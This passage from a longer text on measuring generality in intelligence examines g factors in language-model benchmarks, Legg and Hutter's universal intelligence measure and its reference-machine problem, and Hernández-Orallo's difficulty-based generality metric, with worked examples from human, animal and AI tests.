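Kearns argues that a general factor in models mainly reflects their size, meaning the number of parameters (adjustable values) they have, rather than a general ability. Size accounted for just under half the variation in his dominant factor. When he included size in the analysis, that factor split into three substantial ones, and he concluded that the original factor was "illusory".

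His results don't support such a strong conclusion. After he removed the effect of size, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48, which is still substantial. In his preferred analysis, he both included size and rescaled the scores to allow for lucky guesses and the maximum score of 100%. When he rescaled the scores without including size, the main factors explained 41%, 37% and 14% of the shared variance, almost exactly as they did with size included. So the rescaling, rather than the allowance for size, seems to have broken up the dominant factor.

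If larger models do better at everything because their size makes them more able, then adjusting for size also removes some of that ability. Adjusting for release date has the same problem because, as Zhu points out, newer models contain real improvements. That adjustment lowered the first factor's share of the shared variance in Zhu's data from 74.5% to 59.6%, and a similar one lowered its share of the total variance in Krakauer's data from 90% to 77%. A strong common factor remained in both studies.

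Krakauer's title refers to a fall in g. The first component explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024 but only 64% among those from September 2024 onwards, when companies began releasing models specialised for step-by-step reasoning. Specialisation could well weaken a general factor. But the earlier group had only eight models and the later one only four, which Krakauer says is too few to confirm the change. When he instead added the models to a single growing sample, the figure stayed above 90%.

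Shared training data is harder to rule out. Krakauer notes that language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, which could make their scores correlate even if they have no general mechanism in common. Thomson's explanation fits such models rather well, because the text contains examples of many small skills, a model with more capacity or more training picks up more of them, and each benchmark tests a sample of them. Companies also train their models with the well-known benchmarks in mind, which could raise many scores together.

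Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed more than 4,000 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard and warn that many are modified versions of a few originals. Counting these as independent cases overstates how much evidence the sample provides. They still found a general factor, along with separate factors for each benchmark, and linked about 40% of the variance in scores to model size.

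All these studies used existing models built by companies and hobbyists, so they could not change the training data while keeping everything else the same. An experimenter could train several models of equal size, leave a different subject out of each one's data, and measure how much the omission lowered scores in other subjects. If leaving out mathematics lowered only mathematics scores, that would favour Thomson's picture of many separate skills.

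### What g does not show about one agent

Even if a single capacity caused all these correlations, g would not measure how general a particular agent is. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* explains that the g factor is a property of a population sample. A hundred identical people would have no g factor, however versatile each was, because their scores would not differ. Pocket calculators with failing batteries might have a very strong g factor, because those with the weakest batteries would make the most mistakes in addition, multiplication and square roots alike. Yet none of them could do anything except arithmetic.

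Psychologists give individuals a g score, which estimates where each person stands in the population. The score does not measure breadth because, like any weighted average, it can be the same for an even profile and a very uneven one. Measuring how general one agent is requires examining its pattern of successes and failures, for instance by checking whether it manages every task up to some level of difficulty.

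A g score also depends on who else took the tests. The same person, with the same abilities, may be above average among adults in one country and below average in another. The correlations behind the score apply only to the population in which they were measured. For instance, the IQ scores of the small program from 2003 did not predict its other abilities.

A further problem is that psychologists need tests on which people get different scores, so they have little reason to include tasks that nearly every adult can do, such as recognising a friend's face, following a simple story or crossing a room without bumping into the furniture. These abilities contribute a great deal to human versatility, and for many years they were very hard to build into machines. Yet if everyone in a sample gets full marks on a task, it has no correlation with anything and cannot affect g. AI researchers lose information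 in the same way when they retire a benchmark because all the leading models score above 90%. The models still have the ability it tested, but a factor analysis of the remaining benchmarks leaves that ability out.

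## Performance averaged over all computable environments

A g score is relative to whoever else took the tests, so a program's score would fall whenever somebody released better programs, even if the program itself never changed. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, therefore looked for an absolute measure that would work for people, dogs, flies and chatbots. They informally defined intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". To avoid choosing the range themselves, they included every environment that a computer program can describe. Their measure goes further than any other measure of generality in trying to remove human choices.

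### Agents, environments and rewards

In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as it can. People train animals in much the same way, since a rat can learn which actions earn it food without having the task explained.

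In one of their example games, someone tosses two 50-cent coins and the player guesses how many heads will come up. The action is the guess, the observation is how the coins land, and the reward is the dollar the player wins for a correct guess. If the coins are fair, the player should always guess one head, which comes up half the time. If the coins are heavily biased, another guess is better, and an intelligent player will notice this after a few rounds.

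Comparing agents by total reward requires deciding how much time they get. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 on every turn, while another earns 0.2 a turn for 80 turns as it explores and 1.0 a turn after that. The first leads 90 to 36 after 100 turns, but the second leads 936 to 900 after 1,000. Legg and Hutter avoid setting a time limit by admitting only environments whose rewards can never total more than 1. An agent's expected total in any environment is then between 0 and 1, and each environment determines when its rewards are available.

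### More weight for simpler environments

Computable environments cannot all have the same weight, because there are infinitely many of them and any equal weight, however small, would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler environments. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. A list of the results of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the list would print it.

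Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. An agent's universal intelligence is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here π is the agent, E is the set of all computable environments, K(μ) is the complexity of environment μ, and V is the agent's expected total reward in μ. This is the usual weighted sum of scores, where the task set contains every computable environment and simpler environments get more weight. An environment with a complexity of 3 bits has a weight of 1/8, and one with 20 bits has a weight of about one millionth.

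Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers but gives 58 as the next. IQ tests score 10 as correct, so they reward people for preferring simple explanations, and Legg and Hutter wanted their measure to do the same.

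The measure ranks some simple agents sensibly. Deep Blue scores very low because chess is one fairly complex environment and it fails almost everywhere else. A basic program that remembers which action has brought the best rewards after each observation scores higher. A program that also remembers its own last few actions scores higher still, since it can succeed in an environment that rewards the agent only for doing the opposite of what it did last time. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, has the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment that fits what it has observed, gives the simpler ones more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI cannot be built because no computer could carry out this calculation.

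Occam's razor is a weaker justification for giving simple environments more weight than it looks. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, points out that it is a rule for choosing between answers, whereas the environments are the questions. An environment with a longer program can be a harder question, so perhaps it should count for more. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. But Hibbard concedes that with infinitely many environments and a finite total weight, the weights must eventually shrink towards zero. A finite number of environments therefore determine nearly all of an agent's score. A lucky first move in a very simple environment can add more to that score than skilful play in a very complex one.

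### Why equal weights do not work

Wolpert and Macready proved in 1997 that all methods of searching for the best solution to a problem do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. Their no-free-lunch theorems show what is wrong with weighting a large but finite set of environments equally, as an examiner might do to avoid favouring simplicity.

A small example shows why. An agent has to guess each digit of a three-digit string of zeros and ones before seeing it. The table gives the number of correct guesses for three agents that all guess 0 first.

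| Agent's rule | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 | Average | Average if 000 and 111 count double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Guess the previous digit | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Guess the opposite of the previous digit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

These rules all average 1.5, as would any other. Whatever digits the agent has seen so far, the next digit is 0 in exactly half of the strings that remain possible, so the earlier digits don't help predict it. Agents' average scores can differ only if some strings are given more weight than others.

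Hibbard proved a similar result for agents that act and receive rewards. He considered environments that have a limited number of internal states and never return to a state they have left, and he gave equal weight to all environments with the same number of states. For each environment that gives a high reward for some action, there is an equally weighted one that gives a low reward for it and is otherwise identical. The agent cannot tell the two apart until it acts, and it never gets a second try. Every agent therefore scores the average of the possible rewards.

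Hibbard concluded that a useful measure must give more weight to environments in which the past is some guide to the future. Some people also conclude that human intelligence must be specialised, but the lesson for measurement is that weighting all environments equally is not neutral, because it amounts to assuming a world without patterns, where intelligence would be useless.

### Dependence on the reference machine

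A program's length depends on the language it is written in, so Legg and Hutter need a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, to define complexity. Many machines would do. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) give the example of two programming languages. A machine like Lisp, which handles lists concisely, would favour agents that are good with lists, while one like Prolog, which handles logical rules concisely, would favour agents that are good at logic.

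Suppose environment X has a complexity of 3 bits on one machine and 6 on another, and the reverse is true of environment Y. Two specialists each earn the full reward of 1 in their own environment and nothing in the other. A third agent, an all-rounder, earns 0.6 in both. Counting only these two environments, the scores are:

| | Weight of X | Weight of Y | Specialist in X | Specialist in Y | All-rounder |
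|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First machine | 1/8 | 1/64 | 0.125 | 0.016 | 0.084 |
| Second machine | 1/64 | 1/8 | 0.016 | 0.125 | 0.084 |

Changing the machine reverses the order of the specialists, and the all-rounder comes second both times. This is odd for a measure of generality, but any average can rank a specialist above an all-rounder when one environment has most of the weight.

The invariance theorem provides a partial answer. Any reference machine can imitate any other by first running a translation program, so switching machines can change complexities by at most the length of that program. This is good enough for many purposes. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, note that when a program predicts a sequence using these weights, changing the machine adds only a limited number of mistakes. But an intelligence score depends on the weights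 themselves, and a 10-bit difference in complexity changes a weight by a factor of 1,024.

Hibbard showed how much the choice of reference machine can distort the scores. For any environment, such as chess against an opponent that Deep Blue always beats, one can design a machine that runs it when given the one-digit program "1" and requires every other working program to start with ten zeros. Chess then has a weight of 1/2, and all other environments together have less than 1/1,000. An agent that always wins at chess scores at least 0.5, while one that loses every game but is perfect at everything else scores less than 0.001. On this machine, Deep Blue, Legg and Hutter's example of a narrow system, would score close to the maximum.

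Leike and Hutter went further and proved that for any agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, some reference machine brings its score as close as you like to the maximum. For the agent that does nothing, the machine gives a very large weight to an environment that behaves normally until the agent acts, and then never gives another reward. AIXI can score close to the minimum. If 99.9% of the weight is on an environment where AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. For agents with a limited lifetime, there is a machine on which all of them score the same, as they would with equal weights. Leike and Hutter call the measure, which Hutter helped to invent, "entirely subjective".

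They also explain why predictors can recover from a bad choice of machine when agents may not. A predictor learns the right answer even when it guesses wrong, but an agent learns only the results of the actions it takes. If its starting assumptions make a safe action look disastrous, it may never try that action and so never learn that it is safe.

Leike and Hutter also proved that no agent can do better than another in every computable environment, which rules out the kind of comparison that seemed to need no weights. If two agents ever choose differently, there is an environment that gives full reward for the first agent's choice and none for the second's, and another that does the reverse. One agent can therefore beat another on every task only if the set of tasks excludes such environments.

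These results do not make every ranking equally reasonable. The proofs use contrived reference machines that hardly anyone would choose for testing a real agent. But these machines are universal, because they can run every program and give every environment some weight. An examiner therefore needs a reason other than universality to reject them, or to prefer Lisp to Prolog as the reference language.

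### Natural machines and realistic worlds

Legg and Hutter knew that changing the machine could change the ranking, but they described their measure as "in no way anthropocentric". They suggested using only simple machines and expected, plausibly but without proof, that switching between them would make little difference to highly intelligent agents.

Markus Müller tried to identify the most natural machines mathematically. His idea resembles a random walk between machines, in which a step is more likely if the program translating between the two machines is short. The share of time the walk spends at each machine in the long run could measure how natural that machine is, but Müller found that no stable shares exist.

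Requiring a short translation program between the machine used for scoring and some standard machine would not be enough, because, as Leike and Hutter point out, someone still has to choose the standard machine. The requirement would rule out machines that need very long programs to do ordinary things, but it would not reliably exclude other bad machines. One version of their machine that favours a chosen agent can imitate a standard machine with a translation program of only 10 bits. The length of the program needed to translate in the other direction depends partly on the favoured agent's complexity, which is about as low as possible for an agent that does nothing.

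Hibbard would choose a machine that suits the world we live in rather than keep looking for a neutral one. He proposes describing environments in an ordinary programming language with built-in arithmetic, and setting lower and upper limits on program length. Much of physics consists of quantities that change smoothly, so similar actions usually have similar results. Short numerical programs tend to behave the same way, which lets an agent learn from situations that are similar but not identical to the present one. Legg and Veness consider going further, with a machine that simulates three-dimensional space and simple physics, or even one on which each challenge is as probable as it is in reality.

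For an agent that lives in a particular world, knowledge of that world can matter more than universal intelligence. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) observes that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, because it would start out knowing nothing about roads. Google's self-driving system is a much better driver, though it would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving.

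A realistic machine is easier to defend than an arbitrary one, because every mind we know of lives in the physical world. It is also much less human-centred than a list of school subjects. But making environments "as probable as in reality" still leaves a choice, because a sperm whale and a human face very different problems in the same universe. Whoever sets the probabilities has to decide whose problems to represent, just as someone who lists animal tasks has to decide which animals to include.

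### From a definition to a test

Even after choosing a machine, nobody can calculate an agent's universal intelligence exactly. This would require finding the shortest program for each environment and ruling out all shorter ones, but there is no general method for telling which programs will run forever. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition need not also serve as a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern of any kind, although in practice they can check only for particular patterns. If they defined randomness as passing those checks, someone could construct an obviously regular sequence that passed them all.

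In 1998, José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado designed an early test based on Kolmogorov complexity, in which people continued series of letters. They graded each series by its approximate complexity. Halmes (2013), in *Measurements of collective machine intelligence*, reports that scores on the test are closely related to IQ. But continuing a series does not involve acting on the world or exploring it, and grading the series was laborious. According to Legg and Veness, finding the complexity of one 15-symbol program required running more than two trillion others.

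Legg and Veness avoid this work by sampling. They produce programs by choosing symbols at random, so long programs come up less often than short ones and they need no separate weights. Their machine uses a very small programming language with eight symbols, plus a ninth they added to produce random values. They discard programs that run for too long, and run each remaining program a second time with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random averages zero.

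Legg and Veness tested six agents, most of them on 10,000 programs. With 100,000 turns in each environment, the agents ranked as expected. From lowest score to highest, they were a random agent, one that only tracked the average reward for each action, three increasingly sophisticated learning programs, and an approximation of AIXI. The order stayed much the same when Legg and Veness made small changes to the machine. With fewer turns, however, the approximation of AIXI lost its lead because it learned slowly. In a practical test, the ranking therefore depended partly on the time limit, which Legg and Hutter's definition had avoided.

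This is encouraging evidence that a simple machine can give sensible results. But Legg and Veness tried only one basic design, as they acknowledge, and they counted the results as sensible because the scores matched what they already believed about the agents. All six agents were computer programs, so the experiment could not show how a person would score on the test.

Nearly 40% of the sampled environments came from programs of ten symbols or fewer, and a substantial share came from programs of 20 or more. Complex environments can therefore matter a good deal collectively, even though each one has a tiny weight. Legg and Veness could not understand many of the environments produced by 30-symbol programs. An agent that did well in those environments might be impressively general, or it might be good at something that is useless to people.

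### The same test for people and a program

In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) gave people and a simple learning program the same abstract exercises. They based the test on a design that Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, had proposed for subjects of any kind. People did not beat the program, which led two of the researchers to doubt their own test.

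Each exercise took place in a network of three to nine cells. Two characters, called Good and Evil, moved around it in the same repeating pattern of actions. Good left positive rewards in the cells it visited, and Evil left negative ones. The subject could see the whole network but did not know which character was which, and had to work out where to go to collect positive rewards and avoid negative ones. Scores could range from −1 to 1, and moving at random would score 0 on average.

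Twenty students and staff from a university department took the test, which had seven exercises and 350 moves in total. They saw coloured squares and meaningless symbols, because a skull and crossbones for Evil would have given people an unfair hint. The program used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much reward each action brings in each situation. It did the same exercises and received a plain description of each cell's contents.

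The people averaged 0.237 and the program 0.259, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.506). Judging from the reported statistics, the true difference could plausibly be anything from a human lead of about 0.05 to a program lead of about 0.09, so the two were close on this test. Both also tended to score lower when the characters' patterns were more complex, with a correlation of −0.26 for people and −0.44 for the program, so the scores were evidently not just noise.

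The program had an important advantage over the people, who only read the instructions before the test. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues had tried 400 combinations of the program's settings, running each through 1,000 practice sessions in random environments, and kept the best. The patterns of Good and Evil were also repeating random sequences, and Legg and Veness suspect that algorithms are better suited to such patterns than people are.

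Insa-Cabrera and colleagues concluded that the test was not general enough because they did not consider Q-learning very intelligent. A better argument is that a test of generality should help predict how its subjects will do at other tasks, and this one did not. The people could also read, cook and find their way home, while a Q-learning program with the same score could do none of these. This argument would hold even if the people had won easily, because it would still have been a mistake to infer from seven small puzzles that they could cook.

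The result is much weaker evidence against universal intelligence itself, because the exercises did not come from a universal machine and Good and Evil never reacted to what the subject did. But a faithful test might not favour people either. Legg and Hutter wondered whether humans would score higher than some learning programs, because much of the human brain deals with information from human senses. If people turned out to be mediocre across all computable environments, we could conclude either that humans are less general than we thought or that most of those environments do not matter, and we could not use the formula to decide between the two.

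Rewards from different environments also may not be comparable enough to average. Legg and Hutter describe a very complex environment that gives the full reward whatever the agent does. Every agent scores 1 there without achieving anything, while a score of 0.3 in another environment might be impressive. Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, argues that averages across different tasks may be meaningless unless the tasks are comparable in difficulty. This is one reason some researchers prefer measures built around difficulty.

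### Generality relative to a distribution of tasks

A reference machine is one way to specify a distribution of tasks, meaning how likely each task is to come up. Majumdar considers claims of generality undefined without such a distribution, and sets nine conditions for artificial general intelligence, including breadth, transfer of learning between tasks, and robustness to small changes. An agent meets the breadth condition if it reaches a set standard on a large enough share of tasks drawn from the distribution.

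He proves that the same agent can be general under one distribution and not under another. The proof may be too easy, because it uses one distribution that contains only a task the agent does well and another that contains only a task it does badly. Neither distribution tests breadth, and AlphaGo could meet the condition for breadth if Go were the only task. A definition of generality must therefore require a varied distribution, but the grain problem makes it hard to say how varied a distribution is.

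Majumdar's second theorem is about how fragile an agent's breadth is when the weights on tasks change. Suppose an agent counts as broad if it fails no more than 5% of the time. If there is any task it cannot do, moving 6% of the weight to that task means it no longer counts as broad. Majumdar describes such changes as "arbitrarily small", which overstates his result. If the agent currently fails 2% of the time, moving 1% of the weight would raise its failures to about 3%, and it would still count as broad. A very small change is enough only when the agent is already close to the limit.

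One way to try to avoid this dependence is to require a good average under every possible distribution. Majumdar shows that, for a finite set of tasks, an agent's lowest average is its score on its worst task, because one distribution puts all the weight on that task. This requirement works for a short list of tasks that an agent could master, but it is useless for all computable environments. Some of them never give any reward, so every agent would score zero.

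Legg and Hutter's measure of generality is relative to a reference machine, but it isn't arbitrary, because it is definite once that machine is named. An examiner who doubts the choice of machine can repeat the test with several quite different ones. If one agent scores higher than another on all of them, the result is unlikely to be an accident of that choice. If the order keeps changing, the examiner should report which agent does better in which kinds of environment and not call either one more general.

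## Success on all tasks up to a level of difficulty

An agent that fails only the hardest tasks can have the same average score as an agent that fails only the easiest ones. The difference matters because an agent that solves hard problems but fails trivial ones is hard to predict. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, a 2021 paper by José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, therefore orders tasks by difficulty before looking at which ones an agent can do. It defines a fully general agent as one that succeeds at every task up to some level of difficulty and at none beyond it. That level can be low, so an agent can be fully general without being very capable.

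The measure uses only one agent's results. Unlike a g score, it need not change when other agents take the test.

### Capability and spread

The measure is based on a graph of an agent's success rate, ψ(h), against task difficulty, h. The agent's capability, Ψ, is the area under the curve. An agent that solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none harder has a capability of 5.

Generality depends on where that area lies. Let H be the average difficulty of the agent's successes, with each level of difficulty counting equally however many tasks it contains. If an agent solves everything up to some limit and nothing beyond it, H is exactly half its capability. If it fails some easy tasks and makes up for them with harder ones, H rises above half. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues turn this excess into a quantity called spread, S, and define generality as one divided by it:

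$$\Psi=\int_0^\infty \psi(h)\,dh, \qquad H=\frac{1}{\Psi}\int_0^\infty h\,\psi(h)\,dh$$

$$S=\sqrt{\Psi\,(2H-\Psi)}, \qquad \text{generality}=\frac{1}{S}$$

Here are three invented agents on a test with difficulties from 0 to 10:

| | Success rate | Capability | Average difficulty of successes | Spread | Generality | Normalised generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 100% up to 5, then 0% | 5 | 2.5 | 0 | infinite | 1 |
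| Agent B | 50% throughout | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Agent C | 0% up to 5, then 100% | 5 | 7.5 | 7.1 | 0.14 | −1 |

All three agents would average 50% on a test with the same number of tasks at each difficulty, but their spreads are very different. Agent C's spread, for example, is √(5 × (15 − 5)) = √50, or about 7.1.

When an agent attempts two tasks whose difficulties are picked at random from the scale, the probability that it fails the easier task and solves the harder one is the square of its spread divided by the square of the scale's length. This probability is 0 for agent A, 25/100 for agent B and 50/100 for agent C.

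The last column of the table allows comparisons between tests with different scales. An agent with a capability of 5 that succeeds equally often at every difficulty has a squared spread of 25, and the largest squared spread possible for that capability is 50. The ratio (S² − 25)/(50 − 25) is therefore −1 for agent A, 0 for agent B and 1 for agent C. Normalised generality is the square root of the ratio's size, with the opposite sign. (The published formula puts the whole ratio under the square root, which does not work when the ratio is negative, so the sign has to stay outside.)

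Anyone who knows the hardest task a fully general agent can do can predict that it will also succeed on every easier one. Of two fully general agents, the more capable one can do everything the other can, so an examiner can rank them without deciding how much each task should count.

The variance of an agent's scores, a more obvious measure of unevenness, does not show how sharply its success drops as tasks get harder. *I.G* (Hernández-Orallo, 2018), an early report on the generality measure, plots two agents that each have a capability of 10.5 and a variance of 0.24. One has a generality of 0.50 and the other 3.98, because the second agent's success drops much more sharply at its limit. Moving the second agent's whole curve four units towards harder tasks raises its capability to 14.5 and leaves its generality at 3.98, so an agent can become more capable without becoming less general.

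Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also use these ideas to explain why general minds might evolve. If harder tasks need more brain tissue or energy, an animal with limited resources does better to succeed at two easy tasks than at one hard one. This argument assumes that the tasks are equally common and rewarding, which is often untrue. A koala, for example, gains much more from being good at eating eucalyptus than from being good at coping with other foods, however easy they are.

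### Where the measure departs from breadth

An agent that fails every task has a spread of 0, so the formula gives it the same generality as agent A. The measure makes sense only if an examiner reports generality and capability together.

A less obvious problem is that, under this measure, an agent can become less general by learning more. Suppose agent A learns to do every task between difficulties 9 and 10 and forgets nothing. Its capability rises to 6, but its spread rises from 0 to √8, or about 2.8, and its generality falls from infinity to 0.35. If generality is how widely an agent's competence extends, agent A has become more general. The measure instead captures how reliably success at hard tasks goes with success at easier ones, which helps to predict what an agent will do.

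The measure also depends on which tasks are in the test. A chess program that solves every chess problem up to some difficulty, and none beyond it, is fully general on a test of chess problems. Adding other kinds of task would show that the program is narrow, since it would then fail most of the easy tasks. The examiner would not have to sort the tasks into subjects, because an agent that neglects any subject has a lower success rate at every difficulty where that subject appears. This is an advantage over methods that compare an agent's average scores in different subjects.

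How much a neglected subject affects the spread still depends on how many tasks the examiner gives it. Suppose an agent solves every task up to difficulty 5 in nine of ten subjects, and no other tasks. If each subject has the same number of tasks, the agent's success rate is 90% up to difficulty 5, and its spread is 1.5. If the examiner splits the neglected subject into two subjects, each with as many tasks as any of the others, the spread rises to 1.9. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues wanted a definition that would not depend on the number of tasks at each difficulty or in each subject. They achieved this for difficulty but not for subjects, so the grain problem remains.

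### A formula that rewards specialists

Dhar and colleagues give a good argument for looking at the whole curve. If two systems have the same average but different curves, we cannot use the average to predict how each will do when the mix of difficulties changes. Agents A and B both average 50% on an even mix, but on a test with no task harder than 5, A would score 100% and B would still score 50%.

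They credit their measure of generality to the 2021 paper, but they define spread by a different formula:

$$S^2=\int_0^\infty (h-H)^2\,\psi(h)\,dh$$

This formula measures how far an agent's successes lie from their own average difficulty. It rewards an agent for having its successes close together, wherever on the scale they are. Here is how the two formulas rate three agents on difficulties from 0 to 10:

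| Tasks the agent solves | Spread, 2021 formula | Generality, 2021 formula | Spread, Dhar and colleagues | Generality, Dhar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything up to 5 | 0 | infinite | 3.2 | 0.31 |
| Everything up to 10 | 0 | infinite | 9.1 | 0.11 |
| Only tasks between 9 and 10 | 4.2 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 3.5 |

Under Dhar and colleagues' formula, an agent that solves only the hardest tenth of tasks on the scale is about 11 times as general as one that solves every task up to difficulty 5. An agent that solves every task on the scale ranks last. They cannot have intended this, since they describe a small spread as success on the easier tasks followed by a clean decline. The ranking also conflicts with their other definition of generality, an expected score over a distribution of tasks, under which the agent that solves everything would rank first. Using the 2021 formula for spread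 would correct the error without affecting their argument about averages.

### Mazes, letters, pictures and smells

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied their measure to results from people, other animals and machines. The AI systems date from 2021 or earlier, so their results are now historical.

In the largest test of individual people, 496 participants each attempted 23 mazes, trying to find a route that collected as many yellow dots as possible. The difficulty of a maze depended on its size, the density of the dots and the number of steps. The average normalised generality was 0.31. By the formula, a person with that score has a spread only about 5% smaller than someone with the same capability whose success is unrelated to difficulty. About 13% of participants had negative scores, meaning they tended to do worse on the easier mazes. Some may have used a strategy that suited only certain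 mazes, such as staying near the middle, but with only 23 mazes each, a few careless mistakes on easy ones could have had the same effect.

No single factor explained more than 12.3% of the variance in the maze results, so there was no dominant general factor. Some participants still had very high generality, which supports the claim that the measure detects something about individuals that a g factor cannot.

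The clearest example of narrowness came from the letter-series test of 1998, on which Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 48 people with 12 programs. Two of the programs, which looked for arithmetic progressions, had high capabilities, between 11 and 12, but were less general than most of the people. They solved some difficult series with this kind of pattern but failed simple ones with another. MagicHaskeller, a system that writes programs from examples and was not designed for letter series, was close to the middle of the human range for both capability and generality.

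In a picture test, 1,472 people, five macaques and six kinds of neural network saw a distorted image of an object and then chose which of two objects it was. The people and macaques saw the image for a tenth of a second. People were the most capable and the most general, followed on both measures by the network GoogLeNet v3. On the easiest pictures, people and macaques always got more than 60% right, where guessing would give 50%, but none of the networks did so consistently. Capability and generality correlated at 0.92 across the eight groups. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues warn that the experiment's design could have caused this correlation, partly because the pictures covered only a small range of difficulties.

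Ten rats took a memory test in which they had to tell a new smell from one they had already met, with up to 72 smells in a session. The measure of difficulty was the number of smells to remember. Most of the rats had low generality because their success hardly depended on that number. Each rat may have been good with some smells and bad with others, or the number of smells may not be what makes the task hard for a rat. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues acknowledge that normalised generality partly reflects how well the chosen difficulty explains the subjects' results, and the score alone cannot show which explanation is right.

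Neither test supports Spearman's idea that general intelligence matters less among more able people. If the idea carried over to this measure, capability and generality would be negatively correlated, but the correlation was 0.03 in the maze test and 0.36 among the people who took the letter test.

Each of these tests used only one kind of task. A high score on the mazes shows that a person is consistent at mazes, not that they can cope with all sorts of situations. Programs even scored as more general than people on the exercises with Good and Evil characters that Insa-Cabrera and colleagues gave to both. Those programs could do nothing else, which suggests that the score measures consistency at one kind of task rather than breadth.

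### Who decides what is difficult

An examiner who uses this measure needs a difficulty function, a rule that assigns each task a number for how hard it is. If the examiner reversed the order of difficulty in the example with three agents, agent A would have the pattern of results that agent C has now. Agent A's normalised generality would fall from 1 to −1, even though it could still do exactly the same tasks.

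Less extreme changes to the difficulty function also matter. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues analysed 419 programs that sorted iris flowers into three species, using two reasonable difficulty functions. One is the number of the ten most similar flowers that belong to a different species. The other is the number of steps needed to classify the flower with a decision tree, a series of questions about its petals and sepals. The most capable program differed between the two functions, and so did the most general one.

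People who agree on the order of the tasks may still disagree about the distances between them. Hernández-Orallo points out that changing to a logarithmic scale, for example, would change an agent's capability. Suppose an examiner replaces each difficulty h with h²/10, which keeps the tasks in order and the scale between 0 and 10. Agent A's capability falls from 5 to 2.5, while agent B, which succeeds half the time at every difficulty, keeps its capability of 5. If the examiner uses √(10h) instead, agent A's capability rises to 7.1, so the choice of scale determines which agent is more capable. Agent A remains fully general under both changes, because it still solves everything up to a limit and nothing beyond it.

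A common way to set a task's difficulty is to measure how many people fail it, but this brings back the human standard that the measure might have avoided. Very few people could remember thousands of places where they had buried seeds, so that task would count as extremely hard, although a Clark's nutcracker does it every winter. If the bird failed at easy tasks such as naming colours, it would look like agent C, because it would succeed at a hard task while failing easy ones. The average person would look fairly general almost automatically, because the examiner has defined hard tasks as the ones that people fail.

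AI systems can have the same problem. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a forum post by a co-author of one attempt to explain such results, describes systems that handle advanced mathematics but may struggle to play Pokémon. That profile is uneven by human standards, but it does not show whether the game is easy by any standard that also applies to other minds.

Using a population of machines instead of people would not help much. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues note that someone could add many copies of a specialised program to the population, until the specialist seemed normal and the other agents odd. They prefer difficulties that come from the task itself, such as the size of a maze or the amount of distortion in a picture. But these quantities are hard to compare across tasks. Nobody knows how many smells an agent would have to remember for the task to be as hard as solving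 a maze of a certain size.

### Difficulty as computation

Computation might provide a common unit of difficulty. Hernández-Orallo, in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, defines a task's difficulty as the logarithm of the number of computational steps needed to find an acceptable way of doing it. The count includes the steps spent trying possible methods and checking whether they work. In one of his examples, a dolphin got a reward for choosing whichever of two panels had fewer dots. Researchers have given similar tasks to angelfish, salamanders and elephants. A task's computational difficulty would be the same for all these animals, and working it out would not require knowing how well people do.

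The letter-series test offers some support, but only for one kind of puzzle and one species. Its difficulty scores came from a version of Kolmogorov complexity that also accounts for a program's running time. The 48 people tested had an average normalised generality of 0.45, so they tended to fail more often on series that were harder by this measure.

Whoever does the calculation must also choose how well an agent has to do for its method to count as acceptable. Finding a method that works 60% of the time may take far fewer steps than finding one that works every time. The number of steps also depends on the choice of reference machine, as scores do in universal intelligence.

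Hernández-Orallo concludes that the difficulty of a question makes sense only in relation to a task with many possible questions. For example, putting the letters "gabcdef" in order is easier than putting "gdaefcb" in order for some methods of sorting, because just one letter is out of place, but not for all methods. If the test contained only these two questions, the simplest method would be to memorise the answer, and neither question would involve any sorting.

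Computation may also be a poor measure of how hard a task is for a particular mind. The definition counts the steps needed to find a method from scratch, but few minds start from scratch. Many animals choose the larger of two amounts of food without any training, because their ancestors often faced that choice. The calculation would include work that evolution has already done, so the task could count as difficult even though the animal finds it effortless.

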